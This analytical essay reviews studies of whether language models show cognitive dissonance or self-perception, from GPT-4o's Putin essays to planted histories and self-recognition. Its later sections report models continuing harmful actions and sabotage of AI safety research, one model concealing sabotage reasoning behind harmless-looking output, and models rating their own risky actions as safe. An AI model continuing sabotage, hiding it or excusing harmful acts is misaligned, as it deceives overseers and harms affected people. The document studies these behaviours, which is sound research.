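Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the essay experiment with 4,898 students in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They based it on a 1983 study with only ten people per group, which had found a choice effect of d = 2.40, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Meta-analyses of such experiments had found average effects of 0.51 and 0.81.

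In nearly every laboratory, the students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university. A third group had a free choice but wrote about unrelated policies.

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy (1–9) | Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing essay, free choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Opposing essay, instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
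| Unrelated essay, free choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Writing the opposing essay had a small effect (d = 0.26), but even these students remained firmly against higher fees.

The missing choice effect is a problem for self-perception theory as well as the usual version of dissonance theory, because an essay written under instruction is weak evidence of its writer's views. Some recent versions of dissonance theory give inconsistency a larger role than choice and fit the result better. Vaidis and colleagues think the students' discomfort also counts against self-perception, which doesn't involve discomfort. But the students who felt more uncomfortable after freely writing the opposing essay supported the policy less, so discomfort doesn't seem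 to have caused the change. The students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which would work equally well with or without a choice.

Models can therefore be compared with two human baselines, because older studies found a large choice effect and the largest test so far found none.

### GPT-4o writes about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution, and then rate Putin on four seven-point questions. Before the ratings, they told the model that the rating task was unrelated to the essay and that it should answer from its broad knowledge instead.

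Their second study had 900 runs, with 150 in each of six groups. In half the runs, they told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but added that they already had plenty of one kind and that the other would help them more. The choice was only nominal, because the researchers discarded and reran the few conversations in which the model refused part of the task. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

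| Essay | No choice | Choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 | +0.395 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 | +0.105 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.168 |

Dividing the gap between the two Putin groups by the typical spread within them gives

no choice: (0.846 + 0.913) / 0.545 = 3.23,
choice: (1.241 + 1.081) / 0.556 = 4.18.

Measured against the unrelated essay, choice added about the same amount to the shift after a favourable essay (0.29) as after a critical one (0.27). Without that comparison, choice seems to matter much more for the favourable essay (d = 0.98) than for the critical one (d = 0.25), but it also raised ratings slightly after the unrelated essay.

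Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by human standards, but comparing values of d exaggerates the difference between the model and people. Repeated runs of one model vary less than a group of students does, and a smaller spread makes d larger. Harvard reports that when GPT-4o had a free choice of essay, it rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after writing a favourable essay than after writing a critical one. The ratings of the students who wrote opposing essays had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points on a slightly longer scale. With that spread, a difference of 1.5 points would give a d of about 0.8, which is still about three times the effect of the essay in the 39 laboratories.

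The shift in both directions also fits dissonance theory poorly. If GPT-4o started with a negative view of Putin, a critical essay would not have conflicted with that view. If it started near the middle, both essays would have conflicted with its view only mildly. Self-perception theory can explain both shifts, because an essay can reveal an attitude whether or not it contradicts an earlier one.

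### Why choice is supposed to matter

Lehr and colleagues accept that much of the shift could come from having the essay in the context. A model that has just written several paragraphs of praise may go on writing praise through pattern continuation. This could explain why the ratings moved even when the model was given no choice. The gap in that condition was about 76% as large as the gap in the choice condition.

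But they argue that it can't explain the rest. An essay in the context should have the same influence whether or not the model chose to write it, unless the model writes better essays when it has a choice. To check this, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays on four measures of quality and favourability. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the choice effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a self, to which it attributes the acts it chooses, but they say this does not indicate consciousness or free will.

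The argument treats the essay as the only relevant text in the context. The instruction before it differed too, and a model can use that instruction to interpret the essay. Suppose a model initially gives a 20% probability that the writer supports Putin. If someone orders the essay, supporters and critics alike will write it, so the probability stays at 20%. If the writer has a choice, suppose that a supporter agrees to write a favourable essay 90% of the time and anyone else agrees 45% of the time. Then

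P(supporter | chose to write it) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 33%.

A model that simply predicts what this writer would say next should give Putin a higher rating. This is Bem's inference, with the model as the outside observer. It requires no drive to be consistent, only a representation of the writer, which the Bayesian and character views already assume. An experimenter could test this by showing GPT-4o another person's essay and the instruction that person received, then asking it to predict that person's ratings. If choice made the same difference to the predicted ratings, the model would be treating itself as it treats any other writer.

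### The critics and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a model does depends on its context, so an experiment can't treat a "context window effect" as a rival explanation and rule it out. They add that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt's format or wording can change a model's output dramatically, and that Lehr and colleagues haven't shown that the choice effect is more than a response to such changes.

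They also repeated the first Putin study in three versions, with the essay written either by GPT-4o or by the experimenters. Ratings moved in the direction of the essay in every version, whoever wrote it, even when the entire exchange appeared in a single message. GPT-4o therefore does not need to write the essay for its ratings to shift, which counts against dissonance as the explanation for the basic shift. But neither the first study nor the repeats included a condition without a choice, so they did not test whether choice makes the shift larger.

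The point about arbitrary prompts applies to the choice effect, but it would apply equally to almost any finding about a model's behaviour. An experimenter could address it by wording the order and the offer of a choice in dozens of ways. If the effect came from a quirk of phrasing, its direction should vary with the wording. Harvard reports that the result also held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, which makes a quirk specific to Putin unlikely, but changing the leader does not test the wording of the choice.

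In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person, since they had described its behaviour as mimicry. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Even if those data showed that GPT-4o's stated views shifted more after its own essays than after the experimenters', Bem's inference could still explain the difference, because a writer's own essay is better evidence of the writer's views than someone else's.

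The 39-laboratory result also makes it harder to call the choice effect humanlike, because GPT-4o behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like the students in the largest test. Lehr told Harvard that cognitive dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language", but the training data probably included decades of writing about dissonance experiments. The model may have learned from it how people are supposed to behave after a free choice.

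### Evidence from other models

Most later studies labelled as dissonance research don't test whether models change their views to justify a freely chosen act. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models on 12 health claims, varying the quality of the opposing evidence and the authority of its source. The models differed considerably in how easily they gave way, though none was much more willing to accept a clearly false claim. This setup creates a conflict between a model's answer and new information, with no freely chosen act to justify. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, report that several models contradicted themselves and rationalised the contradictions, but the study did not use induced compliance. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found strong self-preference in about 20,000 queries.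 That bears on whether models have some analogue of a self, but a model could favour itself without changing its views to fit its actions. None of these studies shows whether the choice effect exists in models newer than GPT-4o.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the classic experiments, although it also used a model from 2024, Gemma 2. In one simulation, a character rated household products, chose one of two to take home, and rated them again. People tend to raise their rating of the product they chose, especially after a hard choice. With no added reasoning steps, Gemma raised its rating of the chosen product by 0.20 points on an eight-point scale after a hard choice and by 0.02 after an easy one. The standard errors were 0.14 and 0.12, so these results are consistent with no effect.

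The researchers then built two versions of the model's instructions, each following one theory. In the Festinger version, the model listed the character's attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts, proposed three ways to resolve any it found, and picked one. In the Bem version, it identified the kind of person the character was, the kind of situation, and what such a person would do. Both versions reproduced the human pattern, with increases of 1.18 and 1.45 points after a hard choice.

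These simulations are weak evidence that models naturally behave as either theory predicts, because the researchers adjusted them until the effects appeared. The Festinger version even included a statement that people usually rationalise completed actions instead of reversing them. But the simulations do show that a model can produce the effect by writing out a few ordinary reasoning steps. An agent in thinking mode could write similar steps unprompted.

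### The argument from statelessness

Dissonance in people appears to involve physical arousal. *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State* cites experiments in which people's skin conducted electricity better, a sign of arousal, both while they wrote an essay against their own views and afterwards. That arousal is still present when a person turns to the next question. Only text carries over from one model call to the next, so it seems that no lingering discomfort could affect the model's next answer.

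The model is stateless between calls, but this rules out only lasting effects that the text doesn't determine. The text includes the essay, so the model can recompute any conflict between the essay and its usual answers at every call. Similarly, someone with amnesia who read in their diary about a lie they had told could feel bad about it again each day.

A stateless model can still have an earlier attitude for the essay to contradict. Its parameters make some ratings of Putin more likely than others before any essay appears, and they stay the same throughout the conversation. A recorded act can therefore conflict with a lasting disposition, which is all that a functional version of Festinger's theory requires. In the simulations by Matyas and colleagues, a conflict led to a written thought that the program added to the character's memory, where it could influence later steps.

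Self-perception theory is even easier to reconcile with statelessness, because it requires only a record of the act and its circumstances. In one respect the theory suits models better than people. People may know what they think from their memories and feelings, without looking at their behaviour, whereas a model has nothing from its past except its trained dispositions and the record.

The argument rules out discomfort that persists independently of the text, but not functional dissonance or self-perception. It also can't establish whether a model feels anything while it processes the text. It predicts that deleting every trace of an act from an agent's history would immediately end any influence the act had on the agent's views.

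### The claims agent after step six

The two theories make different predictions about the claims agent. When it denied the first claims, it hadn't yet read the full clause and thought it was applying the policy correctly. Those denials contradicted nothing it believed, and they are weak evidence of its attitude to wrongful denials, so self-perception gives it little reason to deny the seventh claim. Dissonance could begin at step six, when the agent discovers that its reading has cost people money. Elliot Aronson's version of dissonance theory, in which the conflict must threaten a person's view of themselves as moral or competent, fits this discovery especially well. It predicts that the agent will look for a reason why the clause supports its old reading, or why the customers weren't really harmed.

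The agents described so far show few signs of dissonance reduction. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed in thinking mode that its trades contradicted its mandate, it decided to sell the stocks instead of defending the trades. Telling agents that unproductive work was their own rather than another assistant's had no clear effect on whether they changed course. Mythos 5's arguments that its target was a simulated person look more like dissonance reduction, because they changed a belief in a way that excused the attack. But a wish to finish the task would produce the same arguments, and so might a general tendency to regard situations as simulated.

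An experimenter could test Festinger's theory against Bem's by giving agents a history in which the company lets them choose between two readings of an ambiguous clause. In some histories the agent would first say that the strict reading was unfair, and in others it would give no opinion. In both cases it would then deny five claims under the strict reading, and the experimenter would ask a copy of the agent which reading was fairer. The same histories without the denials would be the baseline. If Festinger's theory is right, the denials should change the agent's opinion more when it has called the strict reading unfair than when it has given no opinion. If Bem's is right, they should change it no more, and perhaps less, because the stated view is already good evidence of what the agent thinks.

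Even a clear change of opinion might not keep an agent on task. The students who wrote in favour of higher fees moved about one point on a nine-point scale, roughly half a point more than those who wrote about unrelated policies, but on average they still opposed the increase. Lehr and colleagues measured only ratings, so the experimenter would also have to give the agent a sixth claim and see whether it followed its new opinion.

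## Whether it matters whose actions the history records

If the claims agent's file says that another handler issued the five denials, the agent should still follow them if it literally copies patterns, but should follow them less than its own if it tries to be consistent with its past. The broader, Bayesian version of the pattern view also predicts that the agent will follow them less, because another handler's conduct is weaker evidence of what the agent will do next. An effect of authorship would therefore be evidence against literal copying, but wouldn't by itself show that the agent tries to be consistent.

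### A first answer, visible or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then asked for a final choice in a second prompt, which either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". This prompt also included advice attributed to a second model, which didn't exist. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

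Hiding a stateless model's answer leaves the model with no memory of it, whereas a person can't be made to forget an answer on demand. The researchers could still read the model's original confidence from the probabilities it had given the two options.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its answer, these rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the advice was blank and the answer was visible, Gemma never changed its answer. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Psychologists call the human version of this choice-supportive bias, in which people think better of an option because they chose it.

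A visible first answer gives the model no new evidence about the city, since the same parameters produced it from the same question. An adviser's answer does. Someone who is 75% sure of option b, and then hears that an adviser with 70% accuracy chose a, should end up with

P(b) = (0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 56%.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as this rule prescribes after opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as much after supporting advice. So it gave opposing advice too much weight. It also trusted its visible answers too much when no advice opposed them. When the answer was visible and the advice opposed it, these two errors largely cancelled out, and Gemma's final confidence was only slightly too high.

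To test whether the model was simply copying the letter it could see, Kumaran and colleagues asked it to choose the even number from a pair, a task it always got right. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible. This rules out blind copying, but the model might still rely on a visible answer when it is unsure, and this task was too easy to test that.

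Another control tests better for literal copying. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, the bias disappeared. Gemma changed from that answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Literal copying can't explain this, because the answer was just as visible as before. Gemma was biased only toward its own answer, although another model's answer should carry more weight because it is at least partly independent.

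An agent can have more reason than Gemma did to stick to an earlier conclusion. Gemma answered without working anything out, but an agent's recorded conclusion may be all that is left of long reasoning it can no longer read.

### Rating an action from one's own turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code patches and emails for correctness or risk. They kept each action the same but changed where it appeared. In the baseline, it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own turn, as something the model had just written or done.

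Models generally rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, they became five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting models reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

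The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. In the coding tests, it often vanished when the patch in the model's turn came from another model, so the patch's position can't fully explain the bias. A general preference for its own code can't fully explain it either, because the model rated its own patch lower when a user presented it. The full effect seems to require both the model's own text and the model's own turn. The computer-use scenarios are a partial exception because some models were more lenient there towards actions the researchers had written.

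Merely telling a model who wrote a patch had very little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a user's message and either said that the model had written them, said that another model had, or did not name an author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten across these conditions.

### Positions the model never held

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that telling a model who gave an earlier answer can strongly affect the opinion it gives. Models answered 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. After measuring each model's usual answer, Wang and Koch presented a different position as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it then gave this position more probability than its usual answer. To see how often the planted position persisted,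 they repeated it in a further request and added an argument for the usual answer.

| Model | Committed: "own" answer | Committed: user's answer | Committed: another AI's answer | Persisted after the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61.2% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% | 42% |
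| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 27% |

Every model adopted a position more often when it was presented as the model's own than when it was presented as another AI's. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, at 74 points, and only 5 points for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o also shifted its view of Putin more after supposedly choosing which essay to write. Instructions affected GPT-5.4 far more than its supposed history did. It adopted a position in 85% of trials when the prompt told it to consider that position, compared with 12% when the prompt presented the position as its earlier answer.

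Wang and Koch also tested which words were responsible. In four models taken together, removing "your" from "Note that your previous answer was" significantly reduced commitment, while removing "Note that" did not. But the models differed a lot. GPT-4o committed in 81% of trials with both elements, 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that" and 11% with neither, so most of its response depended on the combination. Because a few words can change the result this much, 91% is an unreliable measure of GPT-4o's tendency to stick with its own previous answers.

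Wang and Koch interpret the persistence figures as showing that a model defends a position because it adopted it a round earlier. But they sent the second request separately, with only the dilemma, the planted line and the opposing argument, so the model had no record of having adopted a position. The last column therefore shows how well the planted line's effect held up against the opposing argument in cases where the line had already worked once. To measure commitment, the second request would have to include the model's own first reply.

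Among positions that a model had adopted, the supposed source made little difference to persistence. For GPT-4o the rate was about 24% for all three sources. The source still affects how many planted positions survive overall, which for GPT-4o is roughly

own answer: 0.91 × 0.24 = 22%,
another AI's answer: 0.17 × 0.24 = 4%.

### Why some studies find no effect

Xiao and Yu attributed the same unproductive searches either to the agent itself or to another assistant, and found no clear difference in how often agents changed course. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this result.

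| Study | How the model learned who the author was | Who produced the text | What the model did next | Effect of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | A statement in the prompt | The model | Answered again | Bias present for its own answer, absent for another model's |
| Khullar and colleagues | Position in the conversation | The model | Rated an action | Large |
| Khullar and colleagues | A statement in the prompt | The model | Rated an action | Usually under half a point out of ten |
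| Wang and Koch | A statement in the prompt | The researchers | Gave an opinion | 5 to 74 points between "own" and another AI's |
| Xiao and Yu | A statement in the prompt | The researchers | Searched for documents | None detected |

Telling the model who the author was mattered in two of these studies and hardly at all in the other two that tried it, so it can't be the deciding factor. What the model had to do next may explain the difference better. People contradict themselves when they give one answer and then another, but not when they search one trail and then try a different one, because they can search a trail without claiming it is right. If models have learned to be consistent in what they say, this would affect their opinions and ratings much more than their choice of method.

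The small effect of stated authorship on ratings fits this explanation less well, because a rating is also an assertion. But the model may have had little to be consistent with, because a patch labelled as its own includes no earlier judgement of the patch. A previous answer of 2 out of 7, by contrast, directly conflicts with a new answer of 6.

The age of the models may matter too. Xiao and Yu tested mostly models from 2026, and the newer models in Wang and Koch's study also responded much less to stated authorship than GPT-4o did. Kumaran and colleagues found the bias they report in Gemma, GPT-4o and o1-preview, but not in any more recent model.

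Xiao and Yu attached both authorship descriptions to the same inserted text, but a model that judges authorship from the text itself may ignore the description. The goal-reversal test also doesn't settle whether agents treat their own work differently, because it had models continue from their own trades but never from identical trades made by another model.

### How a model could recognise its own words

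A stateless model can't remember writing a sentence, but it can calculate how likely it would have been to write it. The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. When the model writes by sampling from its own predictions, the expected surprise of each token equals the entropy of those predictions,

H = −Σ p ln p.

If a text keeps surprising the model more than its own writing would, someone else probably wrote it. G. and Lindsey found activity inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that tracks surprise. When they pushed this activity towards higher surprise, the model became less confident about the next token. This may partly explain why trained models are more confident when reading their own answers. That effect was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

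Low surprise doesn't prove authorship, though. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%. Its own writing will have an average surprise of 0.67 at that point. A writer who always picks the likelier word will average only 0.51, so a test based on low surprise would favor that writer's text over the model's own. This can also happen with real text. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), surprise did not consistently separate Llama models' news summaries from human ones when the prompt was unavailable, and for Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, the human summaries tended to have lower surprise than the model's own.

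A model can also compare a text with what it was about to write. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to pick a food and discuss it, but began the answer themselves with words about haggis. When asked afterwards, the model usually reported that someone had started its answer. The researchers then swapped the computations it had saved while reading the original question for those from a question about haggis. With this and similar replacements, the probability of such a report fell below 1% for four of the five topics they tested.

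The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on it. The comparison also didn't depend on the activity that tracks surprise. A model could therefore react to unfamiliar text without being able to say that it was unfamiliar. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models compare the text produced with their earlier intentions.

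### Whether models notice prefilled text

Models are poor at recognising their own writing when asked directly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested them on texts by ten models. If each wrote an equal share, a model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time, and most models did worse than that. They seldom claimed any text as theirs, and when asked to name the author, they did about as well as random guessing.

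Wang and colleagues made the task easier by inserting text that contradicted harmless preferences each model expressed consistently. If a model preferred indie games to blockbusters, for example, they inserted an argument for blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. With the most helpful instructions, it disowned 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

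Noticing an insertion was almost uncorrelated with resisting it (0.08). After a fabricated earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still claiming the turn as its own. In 4% it disowned the turn but went along with it. Models mainly disowned text when its style was unfamiliar, and mainly departed from it when the preference it expressed was unfamiliar. So an agent that abandons a planted history may just be returning to its usual behavior, without suspecting that someone else wrote that history.

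Harmful text is a less reliable test, because a model may disown it out of disapproval. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, forced ten open models to begin harmful replies and then asked whether they had intended them. Where the forced opening had changed a model's behaviour, the models still said they had intended the reply 25.3% of the time on average. Qwen3-14B did best, saying it had intended 12.7% of these replies and about 87% of its ordinary ones. But when asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not anyone had.

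Agents' records contain other misleading cues about who acted, such as whether the work succeeded. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 said that nearly all the coding runs it saw were not its own, including most of the successful runs it had produced. A claims agent might similarly take the errors in wrongful denials as evidence that someone else issued them. It would then have no need to justify the denials, and its record would put less pressure on it to continue issuing them.

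Models also rarely mention, unprompted, that their history has been changed. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in a conversation and asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the change. If an agent doesn't mention a planted history, that is therefore poor evidence that it has accepted the history as its own.

To find out whether authorship keeps an agent on task, researchers would need to measure what it does next after work it has actually done. They could give the claims agent a misleading summary of the policy, let it deny five claims, and then show it the full clause. In half the runs, they would replace its write-ups of the denials with another model's, with the same decisions and stated reasons. The agent would then rate the five denials and, in a separate copy of the run, decide the seventh claim. If it rated the denials more leniently when the write-ups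 were its own, but decided the seventh claim correctly equally often in both conditions, authorship would bias its judgment of past decisions without making it more likely to repeat them.

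## Continuing a harmful task, and what each stage of training changes

Most of the histories in the experiments so far contained mistakes, wasted searches or trades that served the wrong goal, and an agent could continue them in good faith. But when the acts are plainly harmful, a model trained to avoid harm has a reason to stop regardless of its task.

### Three harmful steps and a choice

In *History Anchors*, published in May 2026, Rodríguez Salgado gave 17 models 100 scenarios from ten fields, including healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. Each scenario lists three harmful actions already taken and offers four next steps: carry on, do something worse, report the problem and stop, or pause and refer it to a reviewer. The first two count as harmful. Every model saw every scenario twice, once with neutral instructions and once with an added sentence requiring it to act consistently with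 the earlier actions. The table shows how often 11 of the models chose a harmful action.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 100% |
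| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

The other six models chose a harmful action in 4 to 37% of scenarios with neutral instructions, and in 55 to 93% with the added sentence.

Rodríguez Salgado stresses that models told to stay consistent often did something worse than before. In one scenario, a student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses and the student's advisor asks for the raw data. Nine models chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions would look planned. But the average scores show that this was not the usual choice. Each action has a harm score that the models never see: −10 for reporting, −6 for referring, 7 for carrying on and 10 for doing something worse. Sonnet's average after the added sentence was 6.81, and with 98 harmful choices only one combination gives that figure:

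(93 × 7 + 5 × 10 − 2 × 10) / 100 = 6.81.

So Sonnet carried on with the task 93 times and did something worse 5 times. By the same method, GPT-5.5 chose the worst action either 8 or 12 times. With neutral instructions, Sonnet's average of −9.80 means it reported the problem in 95 scenarios and referred it in the other 5.

### What the zeros rule out

With neutral instructions, six models never continued a harmful task after three harmful actions in a row. This is strong evidence against the literal form of pattern continuation, that these models copy whatever their context shows.

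The Bayesian form can explain the zeros only with further assumptions. Suppose the odds that a harmful process is writing the record start at 1 to 9,999 and each step multiplies them by five, as in the example of the careless claims handler. After three steps, the chance is still only about 1%. But five is too low a factor for these scenarios, because an honest assistant would hardly ever pay for an exam paper it knew had been leaked. If the factor is 100 instead, three steps bring the odds to 1,000,000 to 9,999, a chance of about 99%, and the model should nearly always continue.

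The model may instead have treated the record as poor evidence of what it would do itself, since the three actions appeared in the user's message and it could easily have read them as someone else's conduct. We therefore can't infer from the zeros what these models would do after harmful turns of their own. The zeros are also weak evidence about goal commitment, because the model is only asked to choose an action and isn't assigned a goal.

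### Consistency or obedience

Rodríguez Salgado attributes the jump to a pressure for consistency that overrides the models' training to refuse. A simpler explanation is that the models followed an instruction, because the added sentence was in the system prompt and the history showed what that sentence required in each case.

As a control, *History Anchors* combined a history of three safe actions with the same demand for consistency. Sixteen of the 17 models then chose a harmful action in at most 7% of scenarios, and GPT-4o mini did so in 8%. This shows that the demand does not cause harmful choices without a harmful history. But an obedient model would also act safely here, because the demand requires it to stay consistent with safe actions. Wang and Koch's work on moral dilemmas also favours obedience as the explanation, at least for GPT-5.4, which adopted a position far more often when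 told to consider it than when told that it had previously held that position.

An experimenter could separate self-consistency from obedience by attributing the three actions to another agent and telling the model to match that agent's conduct. Harmful choices should fall sharply if the models were trying to be consistent with themselves, but change little if they were obeying the instruction. A second test could directly order the models to take the harmful action, without mentioning consistency. If they refused this order but complied with the demand for consistency, appealing to past conduct would have an effect that an ordinary instruction lacks.

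Companies have good reasons to write such instructions. An insurer might well tell its claims agent to treat similar claims alike. After step six, that instruction would support another wrongful denial, and an agent that issued one might be following the instruction rather than defending its earlier decisions.

### How many harmful steps it takes

Rodríguez Salgado also varied the number of prior harmful actions while keeping the demand for consistency. After two safe actions and one harmful one, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful action in all 100 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 in 44 and GPT-5.5 in 3 or fewer. With two harmful actions, the rate was 98% for Sonnet and 76% for GPT-5.5, although the abstract says that GPT-5.5 needs three harmful steps.

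The latest action was harmful in every mixed history, so we can't tell whether the number of harmful actions matters or just their position. "Consistent" is also ambiguous when two of the three actions were safe. Putting the harmful action first would show whether Gemini follows the most recent step or gives special weight to harm wherever it occurs.

A repeat of the original condition, with three harmful actions, gave quite different results for some models. Opus 4.7 fell from 91% to about 70%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 22% to 5%. Each figure comes from one answer per scenario, so differences of 20 points between models may not mean much. A rise from 0% to over 90% is much too large to be explained by this variation between runs.

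### Models that resisted and models that needed no prompting

Within OpenAI's GPT-5 line, the smaller models resisted the added sentence much better than the larger ones. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that stronger models are better at continuing a pattern of behavior, harmful or not. Smaller models might also follow this kind of instruction less reliably. Testing them on a harmless strategy, such as always choosing the cheapest supplier, would help distinguish these explanations. If Haiku 4.5 also failed to keep to that strategy, its 14% would reflect weak instruction-following more than a stronger aversion to harm. Haiku did not resist in a scenario about concealing an outbreak of infection, and neither did any other model except GPT-5.4 nano.

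The paper's claim that the flagship is always the most affected model in its family holds less well for Anthropic's models, because Opus 4.7 was less affected than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 in both runs.

At the other extreme, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful action in 76% of scenarios when it wasn't asked to be consistent. Part of this was a preference for certain positions in the list, because the rate fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options. Half the options were harmful, so a model choosing at random would choose a harmful one 50% of the time. Rodríguez Salgado used the safe and mixed histories only with the demand for consistency, so we have no rate for Gemini with a safe history and neutral instructions, and can't tell how much of the 47% the harmful history caused.

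Rodríguez Salgado turned thinking off wherever the provider allowed it and asked models for only their chosen action. Thinking might lower these rates, since it removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task, or it might raise them if a model reasoned carefully about what the instruction required.

### Sabotage already under way

The UK AI Security Institute has tested harmful histories in a setting closer to real agent work. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), Kirk, Souly and colleagues had four Claude models act as research agents inside an AI company. Some runs only gave the model an opportunity to undermine the research. In others, a separate model wrote a record of an agent starting to sabotage the work, and the researchers cut the record off and had the tested model take over from there. They checked whether it corrected the damage or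 actively continued the sabotage.

None of the four models started sabotage unprompted. When they took over a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The harmful history therefore had some effect on three of the models, but in the great majority of cases they did not continue the sabotage. This is further evidence against simple copying, this time from a record of agent work instead of three lines in a user's message.

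Mythos Preview was also more deceptive when it did continue. The UK AI Security Institute's post about the study, which has the same title, reports how often a model's reasoning discussed sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless. When the planted history included reasoning about sabotage, this happened in 65% of Mythos Preview's continued attempts and in 5 to 8% of those by Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The history can't be the whole explanation. A model continuing a saboteur's record might conceal its work because most sabotage involves concealment, but the other two models also continued such records and seldom hid what they were doing. The institute says it doesn't know the cause.

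### Results for later models

AISI repeated the tests for two of Anthropic's later releases. Anthropic published the results in June, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in July, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The table shows how often each model actively continued the sabotage.

| Model | April | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | – | – |
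| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 14% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 0.1% |

Opus 5's rate is 2 cases out of 1,482. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on these tests, so the July figures are the latest.

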